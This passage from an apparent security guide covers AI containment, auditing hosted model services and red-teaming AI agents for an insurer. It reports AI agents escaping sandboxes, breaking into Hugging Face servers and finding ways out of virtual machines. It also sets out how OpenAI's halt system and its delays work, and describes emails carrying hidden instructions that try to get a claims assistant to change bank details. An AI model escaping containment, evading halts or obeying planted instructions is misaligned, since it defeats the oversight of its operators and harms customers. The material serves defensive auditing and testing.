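The insurer gains more by removing the shared cause of failure from its two controls than by adding a third that depends on the same identity system. Without the shared cause, both controls fail together only 0.09² = 0.81% of the time. With a third control that also fails 10% of the time and uses the same identity system, all three fail together 0.01 + 0.09³ = 1.07% of the time. Adding more such controls cannot bring the figure below 1%, because the shared cause disables them all. Removing the shared cause may also be cheaper than adding a control.

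These figures cover accidental failures. An attacker who learns that both controls depend on the identity system may be able to disable it deliberately, which would make the 1% a poor estimate of the risk. The rates are also hard to measure. The insurer would need roughly 1,500 trials of both controls together to distinguish a joint failure rate of 1.8% from one of 1% with the usual statistical confidence.

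The insurer can more easily look for shared causes directly, by writing the "only if" lists for two controls side by side and finding the entries that appear on both. Likely ones are the identity system, an administrator's account, a network service such as DNS, and the one engineer who understands both controls. The insurer can then use a chaos experiment to remove a shared dependency briefly and see whether both controls fail.

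A shared model is a less obvious example. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and redundant agents check one another's outputs. If the insurer runs its claims assistant and its checking agent on the same model, a sentence that misleads one could well mislead the other. A different model should help, though models with similar training may still share some weaknesses. A fixed rule that no agent may change bank details without the customer's confirmation doesn't depend on a model.

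### OpenAI's programme of repeated tests

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed recent example of a company repeatedly testing its own containment. It describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI strengthened these safeguards after its agents escaped in July.

OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. For models still in training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it considers trained behaviour not yet reliable enough by itself, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

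OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection. Three layers enforce this. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet. After the September escape, OpenAI also added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent.

OpenAI then attacks these layers continually, using teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet or cross a boundary. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) indicate that these attacks have found weaknesses, including ways out of the virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These findings are a good reason to keep attacking, since a design that looked isolated on paper had already failed twice in three months.

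#### How the halt order works

OpenAI also built a central halt system, which its *Control Room* (2026) says stops a job's model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

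This design removes several conditions. A researcher doesn't have to build a stop function into each program, because the refusal happens where the model runs. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning it refuses requests for model output until the service returns. Control Room connects to every research job that runs a model, but so far this safeguard covers only jobs that use frontier models. OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs.

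The 35 seconds come from stored permissions. To save time, the software reuses a recent approval for a short while before checking again, so OpenAI's halt system also has the problem of stale "allow" decisions. The difference is that OpenAI knows the maximum delay and is working to reduce it to zero.

The figure covers only the last part of a response. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. If that person had ordered a halt at once and it had taken the full 35 seconds, the run would have ended after less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. An organisation that copies the halt system should therefore time the whole sequence, from the first forbidden action to the last output.

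The offline rule also has a limited scope. 日本時事新聞 reports that before a public release, OpenAI's staff use new models outside the isolated environment, and there the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage it relies more on the model's training, automatic classifiers and monitoring, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

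#### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can confirm fairly little of this. The Japanese and Chinese reports add detail, but they relay OpenAI's description and so are not independent sources. METR and Redwood Research examined agents' behaviour over one week in July, months before OpenAI announced the halt system. OpenAI has outside organisations test its most capable models before release, but testing a finished model does not show that the training environment is sealed.

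OpenAI's account still deserves some credit. The company disclosed that its automatic stop failed in September and that its own models found holes in the containment, and it could have left both out if it only wanted to reassure people. The design also makes sense, because a halt at the model server depends on fewer conditions than one inside each program.

Outsiders can discover failures more easily than successes. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion because the agents broke into its servers. Six months without a reported incident at OpenAI could mean that the containment held or that an agent got out unnoticed. Better evidence would be a record of how long every unannounced halt drill took, with an outside observer choosing when to give each order.

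## Testing what a model service claims

The insurer can break into its own model server to see whether a control holds, but its coding agents use a vendor's model, which it can only test by sending requests and studying what comes back. It takes four claims on trust: that the vendor isolates its customers from one another, that the answers come from the named model, that the server runs the software the vendor describes, and that encryption hides the conversation. Outsiders can test part of each claim, sometimes for a few dollars.

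### Separation between customers

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word. Many providers reduce this work with prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This saves enough computation that OpenAI has offered a 90% discount on cached input.

A cached prompt also gets a faster response. If all customers share one cache, anyone can guess the beginning of a prompt, send it, and infer from a quick response that somebody else sent it recently. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this leak into a test that needs only two accounts:

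1. The "attacker" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters and records how long the first token takes to arrive. Nobody has sent that prompt before, so the cache cannot help.
2. The "victim" account sends a different random prompt, once or several times.
3. The attacker account sends a prompt whose first 95% matches the victim's, and records the time again.
4. The auditor repeats this, in random order, until there are 250 times of each kind.

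The null hypothesis is that the provider does not cache prompts across these two accounts. If so, the victim's prompt does not affect the response times, and both sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every duration, the test compares the share of responses in each set that had arrived by then, and it finds the largest gap. For example, if 70% of the matching prompts but 20% of the fresh ones had a response within 0.4 seconds, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. With 250 times in each set, a gap of just under 30 points meets the researchers' threshold, a p-value below one in 100 million, so false alarms should be extremely rare.

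Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of them, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. The most demanding version of the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models, so customers can easily afford to run it.

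A clean result is harder to interpret. DeepSeek openly caches prompts and reports the number of cached tokens in each response, yet the timing test found no difference. The token counts showed that DeepSeek kept users' cached prompts separate, which the timings alone could not have established. An auditor should check both the timings and the token counts.

#### How much a shared cache gives away

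Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt. An attacker has to guess each token exactly, and each guess is itself cached, which spoils a second measurement. They describe a simulated extraction by other researchers that needed more than 200 measurements per token even without network delays. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment, citing work that rebuilt prompts token by token when the cache stored each token separately. It also confirms that the timing signal persists on recent serving software, where a cached prompt took about a fifth of the usual time. For the insurer, the realistic risk is probably that someone confirms a good guess, such as whether the insurer uses a particular set of instructions, rather than that someone reads its source code.

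#### When a reseller removes the separation

Even if a provider separates its customers correctly, an intermediary can undo that separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers. OpenRouter uses its own credentials by default, so all its users appear to a provider as one customer.

Fahey chose three providers that isolated their direct customers and repeated the test through OpenRouter, between accounts that should have been separate. At Groq, the token counts showed a cache hit every time, although the timings alone would not have revealed it. At Fireworks, the timings clearly showed a leak. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests hit the cache, far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection by token count. Those hits were probably not coincidences, because the prompts were random, but the leak was small. When users supplied their own provider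 keys through OpenRouter, the accounts were again isolated at all three providers.

This is the shared service account problem again. The provider's decision was sound, but it was about OpenRouter, not the person sending the prompt. If the insurer buys access through a reseller, it should run the test through that reseller rather than rely on the provider's documentation.

Giving every user a separate cache closes the leak. *Mirage* (2026) describes a drawback of that fix, which is that the service can no longer reuse cached work across users whose prompts begin the same way. Gu and colleagues expect this loss to be small because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Both can be right, because strangers' own questions have little in common, but thousands of users of one application may all send the same long instructions first.

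The cache is also only one place where customers might meet. The test does not cover stored files, logs or backups.

### The model behind the name

A provider can save money by replacing the advertised model with a smaller one, or with a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. This matters for security because a customer's tests of how well its agents resist hidden instructions may not apply to the substitute. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the operator can put any name in its instructions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that substitution is hard to detect from outside because the customer has no access to the model's weights, and a dishonest provider can substitute at random or serve the real model whenever it recognises a test.

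#### Comparing two sets of answers

The usual method goes back to Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, using the same prompts and settings, then asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Individual answers vary, so the comparison uses a distance between the sets called the maximum mean discrepancy:

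MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here *a* and *a′* are two answers from the trusted copy, *b* and *b′* are two answers from the service, *k* scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The trusted copy answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%. The service gives each answer half the time.

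| Pair | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Two answers from the trusted copy | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Two answers from the service | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| One from each | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether a figure like that could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the real answers from both sources, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the discrepancy, then repeat this many times with new splits. If the original figure exceeds nearly all the figures from the random splits, the sources differ.

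For longer texts, Gao and colleagues define *k* as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model they had quantised or watermarked. It was much less likely to detect the mildest kind of quantisation they tried.

The researchers then tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published. The test was set to flag no more than about 1% of faithful services, so chance cannot explain eleven. But a difference does not show cheating, since a provider may have disclosed its quantisation or made a mistake in the settings. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test.

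The method needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run Llama, but nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-5 independently, so an auditor has to use OpenAI's own service as the reference. That can show whether a reseller's GPT-5 matches OpenAI's, but not what OpenAI itself is running.

#### What later audits found

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They audited 24 model endpoints at three of these resellers with a fingerprinting tool that sends set questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a medical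 exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often their tests were wrong, using six endpoints they had built themselves.

| Test | Honest endpoint flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by mistake. However, the three substitutions in the trial copied patterns already seen in the market, so a cleverer substitution could escape detection more often. A match with another model makes a swap probable but not certain, and it does not establish what the reseller intended.

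These were unofficial sellers, some of which have since closed, so the failure rate doesn't apply to a company that buys directly. Ordinary commercial resellers are a closer comparison, and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports silent substitutions and billing errors among ten of them. The insurer could easily copy one of the audit's checks, a 25-turn conversation in which the tester states a preference early on, changes it midway, and asks about it at the end. If the model can't recall it, the reseller may have dropped the start of the conversation to save money. In an agent's conversation, the start often contains the instructions about what the agent must not do.

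#### Substitution on only some requests

A reseller could also swap the model on a fraction of requests, which dilutes the evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect this by asking for random numbers and strings. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits. The auditor first learns how often the real model and a likely substitute produce a string that is unusual for the real one, then measures the service:

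share of requests swapped = (*f* − *h*) / (*s* − *h*)

where *f* is the rate of unusual strings from the service, *h* the rate from the honest model and *s* the rate from the substitute. If those rates are 20%, 2% and 62%, the service is swapping (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 30% of requests.

In the paper's experiments, the method detected swaps affecting 30% of requests about 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. This result covers only pairs of models that the probes could tell apart well enough. Rarer swaps need many more requests to detect. Even if every answer from the substitute model revealed the swap, an auditor would need about 300 random requests for a 95% chance of catching one that affects 1% of requests.

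They also compared providers that offered the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in software. A customer who insists on an exact match will so reject almost every provider. It is more useful to rerun the tests that matter for the job, such as the insurer's own checks on hidden instructions, on each candidate service.

A determined cheat could defeat any of these tests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin mention research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that audits based only on outputs have limited robustness, and that many alternatives need access that customers of hosted models don't have. The insurer can make cheating harder by mixing its test prompts with ordinary work and sending them from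 an ordinary account.

### Checking the computation itself

A more direct check is to run the same request again on trusted equipment and compare the answers. However, the answers can differ even when the service is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which changes with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent to the same model 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely next token.

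One solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, rechecks it with additions in a fixed order, and redoes any part that doesn't match before the user sees it. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of a verification service, argues that repeatability lets people settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are identical. But the checker needs the same hardware and software as the provider.

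Karvonen and colleagues check a provider's output with a method that tolerates small differences. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a provider and a checker using the same seed should nearly always choose the same token. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while a different model or setting produces more and larger ones.

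The method could almost perfectly identify a heavily quantised model within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. When the checker allowed for several types of hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight change in one model's randomness setting.

Tests can catch faults as well as dishonesty. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, a bug at Anthropic systematically stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. It put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. They also cite a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some had only 61–72% agreement with the reference on rough measures of how the model called tools. Such differences are worrying when an agent can change records.

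A customer can already use this method with an open model by switching off random sampling and replaying the answers on its own copy of the model. Only the vendor has a closed model's weights, so the vendor or an inspector it allows in has to do the checking.

Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle remove that limit, because they let a provider prove mathematically that it ran a particular computation without revealing the weights. But they are still too slow to be practical in the work that Karvonen and colleagues review. One system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

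### The software on the server

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about what software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory separate from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. A typical check goes as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the software loads into the protected area, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
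2. **Signature.** The customer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the hash with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer.
3. **Comparison.** The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the value expected for the approved software.
4. **Release.** If they match, the customer encrypts its data so that only the protected area can read it.

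This is much stronger than a vendor's description of its own server, but it replaces trust in the operator with several narrower assumptions.

*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes that people generally assume the chip maker is honest and its keys are secret, but that there is some risk they are wrong. Anyone who obtains a signing key may be able to make a false attestation that looks genuine.

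A hash identifies the approved program but doesn't show whether it is safe. An approved program that writes every prompt to an unprotected log will still pass the hash check. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the expected hash.

The measurement may not cover everything that matters. The operator may load the model's weights after the measurement, or pass the request through a router outside the protected area. The customer should ask what the measurement hash includes and where the data leaves protection.

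**Nobody tampers with the machine.** Most security models for applications leave physical attacks out because they require resources and skill.

#### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, two research projects, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that the last assumption can fail in practice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both placed a device between a computer's memory and its circuit board. When current processors encrypt the same data at the same place in protected memory, the result is always the same, and both attacks exploited that regularity to extract secrets. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations.

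Fixing the regularity requires changing the hardware. AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of these memory attacks, but not all. Existing machines are protected mainly because an attacker needs physical access to them, and *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist such attacks better.

Physical security works well against outside intruders, but it is less reassuring to a customer that wanted attestation because it didn't trust the operator, since the operator controls access to the building. For that customer, attestation now depends partly on the physical security it seemed to make unnecessary.

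Physical security doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only method of extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A customer should therefore ask which processor a service uses and which of that processor's protections researchers have already broken, because a claim of "hardware-backed security" is too vague to test.

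#### Attesting what an agent does

A server whose software hasn't changed can pass attestation even while an agent on it follows an attacker's instructions. The supercomputer system that Li and colleagues built therefore attests behaviour as well. Each machine sends signed evidence of its agents' actions to a central verifier, every second in their tests. The verifier issues random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports. It also raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, because two hijacked agents could pass data that way without either looking suspicious alone.

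The evidence is only as reliable as the system that collects it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without administrator access and never compromises the verifier's signing keys. The agents at Hugging Face obtained administrator access across several clusters, so an attacker who starts without it may gain it during a serious attack. The design is also better suited to organisations that run their own agents than to those that buy them, because a vendor that hosts the agent would normally run the verifier too.

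### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not their length or timing. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. Each encrypted message is a fixed amount longer than the original, so anyone watching the network sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that reflects the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that sequence reveals the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

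The paper measures success by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means that the classifier finds every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The paper's text puts 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but its detailed results list only 13 at 98% or more, and 17 above 97%. On either count, the leak affected models from most of the large providers, though Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

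For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also project that an observer could find 5–20% of conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on it. This is the study's most alarming result but also its least certain, because a classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer looking through a million unrelated conversations and 100 on the topic might get 20 correct matches and 256 false ones. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. However, the attack improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could collect far more than they did.

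#### Which providers fixed it

McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's and Microsoft's fix adds text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer.

| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini at Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
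| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions look small, partly because the researchers chose a model that resisted the defences. They judge that padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk for now. That is plausible, because a modest loss of precision produces a great many false alarms when the topic is rare. But the researchers work for Microsoft and are assessing a fix that Microsoft uses.

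The insurer can do its own rough check for padding by asking the service for the same short, fixed answer 20 times and recording the sizes of the encrypted messages. If the sizes are identical every time, the service probably isn't adding random padding. The insurer can also turn streaming off where the service allows it, so that an observer sees only the total length of the answer and how long it took. People would then have to wait for the whole answer, but this matters little for coding agents that work in the background.

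### What a contract or inspection must supply

An outsider cannot measure whether a vendor keeps some of its promises. If the vendor promises to delete the insurer's source code after 30 days but forgets a backup, the service's responses will not change. An outsider also cannot measure whether the vendor keeps its promises about which employees may read the code and whether it trains models on it. The insurer can plant a fake password in a file it sends and set an alert for anyone who tries to use it. An alert would be strong evidence that someone had seen the file, but it would not show where the leak occurred, and years without an alert would prove very little.

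The insurer therefore needs the vendor to commit to specific facts, and needs someone with inside access to check them. Ideally, the vendor would neither choose nor pay that person.

| Subject | What the contract should state | What an inspector should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Who shares a cache with whom, and notice before that changes | Settings for caches, files, logs and backups |
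| Model identity | The exact version and numerical precision, and notice before either changes | Deployment records, and a sample of requests replayed on a reference server |
| Software | The expected hash, what it covers and which processor produces it | The source code behind the hash, and who can enter the machine room |
| Encryption | Padding, or the option to turn streaming off | Whether padding applies on every route, including resellers |
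| Stored data | How long the vendor keeps prompts, who may read them and whether it trains on them | Deletion records, backups and staff access logs |

Gu and colleagues ask providers to publish the first item in that table, the level of cache sharing, so that customers can organise their accounts with that in mind. For example, a company that knows its vendor shares a cache within each organisation can open separate organisations for teams that shouldn't see each other's work. A small customer may have only published facts like this to go on, since few vendors will let a buyer of a dozen subscriptions send an inspector.

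## Red-team review

Each test so far checks one control or one vendor's claim, but attackers can combine weaknesses that look harmless separately and use routes that nobody put on the map. In a red-team review, people or AI models attack a system with permission, so that the organisation learns about such attacks before someone hostile tries them.

### Chains and unlisted routes

Suppose the insurer has five findings on file, and its staff have rated each one as minor:

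- The test environment can upload files to the package mirror.
- Coding agents install new versions of libraries without asking anyone.
- One developer's laptop holds a key to a shared folder of settings files.
- An old file in that folder contains the claims assistant's credential.
- The claims database accepts that credential from callers who skip the gateway.

Together, the five weaknesses let an agent in the test environment change customers' bank details, even though each rating is reasonable on its own. The mirror holds no customer data, for example, and a credential in an old file does little harm if only a few developers can open the folder.

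A search of the topology map would find this path only if every step were on the map. If nobody remembers the old settings file, the map has no arrow from the folder to the assistant's account. A red team would find the file by getting into the folder and reading its contents. Other routes are missing because their owners never thought of them as part of an AI system. For example, a nightly backup job might copy the claims database to storage that the test environment can read.

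A small fault can also lead to a series of failures across agents. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a planning flaw makes agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents start producing false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool, whose instructions spread to a second agent and expose sensitive data. A reviewer who tested each agent separately could easily miss these failures.

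There is good evidence that careful design doesn't remove unlisted routes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and chose not to plant a way in, but two AI models still found ways in. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

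### Running a review

The insurer should start with an objective that names an effect it wants to prevent, such as changing the bank account on a claim. Everyone can agree afterwards whether the team achieved that, whereas "test the claims system" has no clear end. The insurer can invent a few customers with claims for the team to test on, so that no real person loses a payout.

The insurer then has to choose the team's starting access. It could give half the team an agent's account in the test environment on the first day, as though someone had already broken in. If everyone started as an outsider with only an email address, the team might spend three weeks trying to get past the firewall, and the insurer would learn little about the controls behind it. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that in the office's 2023 exercises perimeter defences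 were effective at most of the commands it assessed, while red teams that got inside were generally successful.

The rules state which systems are off limits, what data the team may open, whom to call if something breaks, and who can stop the review. For AI systems, they also need to protect outsiders, because an agent with a web browser can reach companies that never agreed to a test. Somebody neutral should manage this. The 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron, a US Air Force testing unit, uses a "white team" to set the rules and make sure the assessment meets its objectives, according to its *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*. At the insurer, two people who neither built the controls nor belong to the attacking team would be enough.

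The review needs weeks rather than days. According to DOT&E, red teams that have longer than a one- or two-week exercise can do quieter reconnaissance and find weaknesses that might otherwise go undetected. A longer review also includes ordinary events, such as a software update or a weekend with one person on duty.

The team should write down every control it meets, including those that stopped it. Here is part of such a record for the insurer.

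| What the team did | Control it met | What the control did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a harmless altered library to the mirror | None | – | Nobody |
| Waited for a coding agent to install it | Human review of code changes | Did not apply to libraries | Nobody |
| Searched the developer's laptop for keys | Endpoint protection | Raised an alert | An analyst, who closed it as a false alarm |
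| Tried the assistant's credential at the gateway | Certificate check | Refused the call | Nobody |
| Used the same credential directly on the database | None | – | Nobody |
| Changed the bank account on an invented claim | Role check | Allowed it | A clerk, two days later |

If the team reported only that it had changed a bank account, the insurer would miss two useful facts in this table. The certificate check worked, and an alert on the laptop could have ended the attack if the analyst had believed it.

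After the repair, the team repeats the same attack to check whether it now fails. It should also look for ways around the repair, because a new rule may block only the route the team used. For instance, if the insurer stops the test environment from uploading to the mirror, an office laptop may still be able to upload to it.

### Penetration tests, red teams and purple teams

People often use these names interchangeably, but the exercises answer different questions.

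| | Penetration test | Red team | Purple team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What flaws does this system have? | Can an attacker achieve this objective, and does anyone notice? | Does each control stop or detect this attack? |
| What defenders know | Usually that a test is under way | Nothing, apart from the few who manage it | Everything, because they work with the attackers |
| Main result | A list of flaws | One or more complete paths, with the time to detection | A measurement of each control, often with a repair |
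| Main weakness | Rarely follows a path into other systems | Leaves many controls untouched | Cannot show whether unwarned staff would react |

Red-team results should record detection separately. Two organisations can look equally weak if judged only by whether the attackers succeeded, even if only one noticed the attack. In August 2026 CISA described red-team exercises at two critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers reached "domain-level compromise" at both, roughly meaning control of the system that manages the organisation's accounts and computers. But only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

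Purple teams are better at getting weaknesses fixed. The 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron says its attackers and defenders can move from finding a weakness to confirming its repair "in hours, not weeks". The claim comes from a leaflet advertising the service, but it's plausible when the fix is a change to a setting and someone who can make that change is taking part. The squadron prefers 120 days' notice, so an organisation may wait months for the exercise to start.

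An organisation that has never tested its AI systems should probably begin with a purple team, because a red team would take the first open route and leave most other controls untested. Once the organisation has fixed the known problems, an unannounced red team is the better test of its staff.

### The US defence department's tests

The US Department of Defense has published results from unusually large zero-trust tests of Flank Speed, the Navy's version of Microsoft's cloud and office software, which has more than 560,000 users. A purple team first assessed it in the summer of 2023 against the department's 91 target-level activities. A second round in spring 2024 covered all 152 activities, which also serve as the department's scoring scheme. According to PEO Digital, the Navy office that developed the service, the second round took two months to prepare and one month to carry out. Flank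 Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

*Department of the Navy’s Flank Speed service sets new standard* (Turner, 2024) lists the participants in that round. They included the research organisation MITRE, two Army bodies with expertise in threats and analysis, Microsoft, and the Navy organisations that built, operate and defend the service. A purple team needs defenders to take part, so this isn't improper, but the result is less independent than one from outsiders alone.

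Thunderdome is the zero-trust architecture of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks for the Department of Defense. DISA's deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, announced in 2025 that Thunderdome had met all 152 requirements. AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* reports that red teams and third parties took part in the testing, but does not give its length.

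#### The case for weeks of attack

Randy Resnick, of the office that manages the US Department of Defense's zero-trust programme, has criticised the practice of red-teaming each system only once. He wants "three weeks or a month on station", with attackers and defenders both working throughout, according to AFCEA's *DoD Implements Zero Trust With Comprehensive Evaluation*. The process would start with a self-evaluation of well over 200 questions. Purple teams approved by the National Security Agency would then test the system, so the department wouldn't have to rely on a vendor's description of its own product.

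The argument is sound, because a tester with a month can wait for an administrator to log in or for a temporary exception to appear, while one with three days has to try the obvious routes quickly. DOT&E, which had no zero-trust programme to promote, reached a similar view from its own exercises. Skilled testers are hard to find, however. DOT&E describes the department's red teams as under-staffed and says they had lost many experienced members who would take years to replace. An ordinary company will find a month of an expert's time expensive, if it can get it at all.

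#### How far the results go

The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch in 2021 instead of adapting an old system. Most organisations have to connect new controls to old software, which is where exceptions accumulate. The Navy's defenders also work full time at a dedicated cyber defence command, and the insurer's staff would probably notice less.

The score of 151 out of 152 also counts activities rather than attacks, and the results do not show how many times the attackers reached their objectives. The testers supplemented penetration tests with demonstrations of the service, and a demonstration can show that a capability exists without anyone trying to defeat it.

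Flank Speed runs on Microsoft's commercial cloud, and DOT&E complained in 2023 that the department had been unable to assess commercial clouds independently because it had limited access to providers' proprietary infrastructure.

Finally, these tests predate today's agents. In 2024 the Navy was mostly protecting people and devices, and the purple team's attackers were people. The results are evidence that a well-funded organisation can put NIST's ideas into practice and that they can withstand a month of testing, but they provide little evidence about an assistant that reads a stranger's email and then edits records.

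### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a red team sends the claims assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions, and none of them gets it to change a bank account. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

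(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about one attempt in 100 would succeed. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can make many attempts. At a success rate of one in 100, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of attempts.

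| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that 100 more attempts include a success, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

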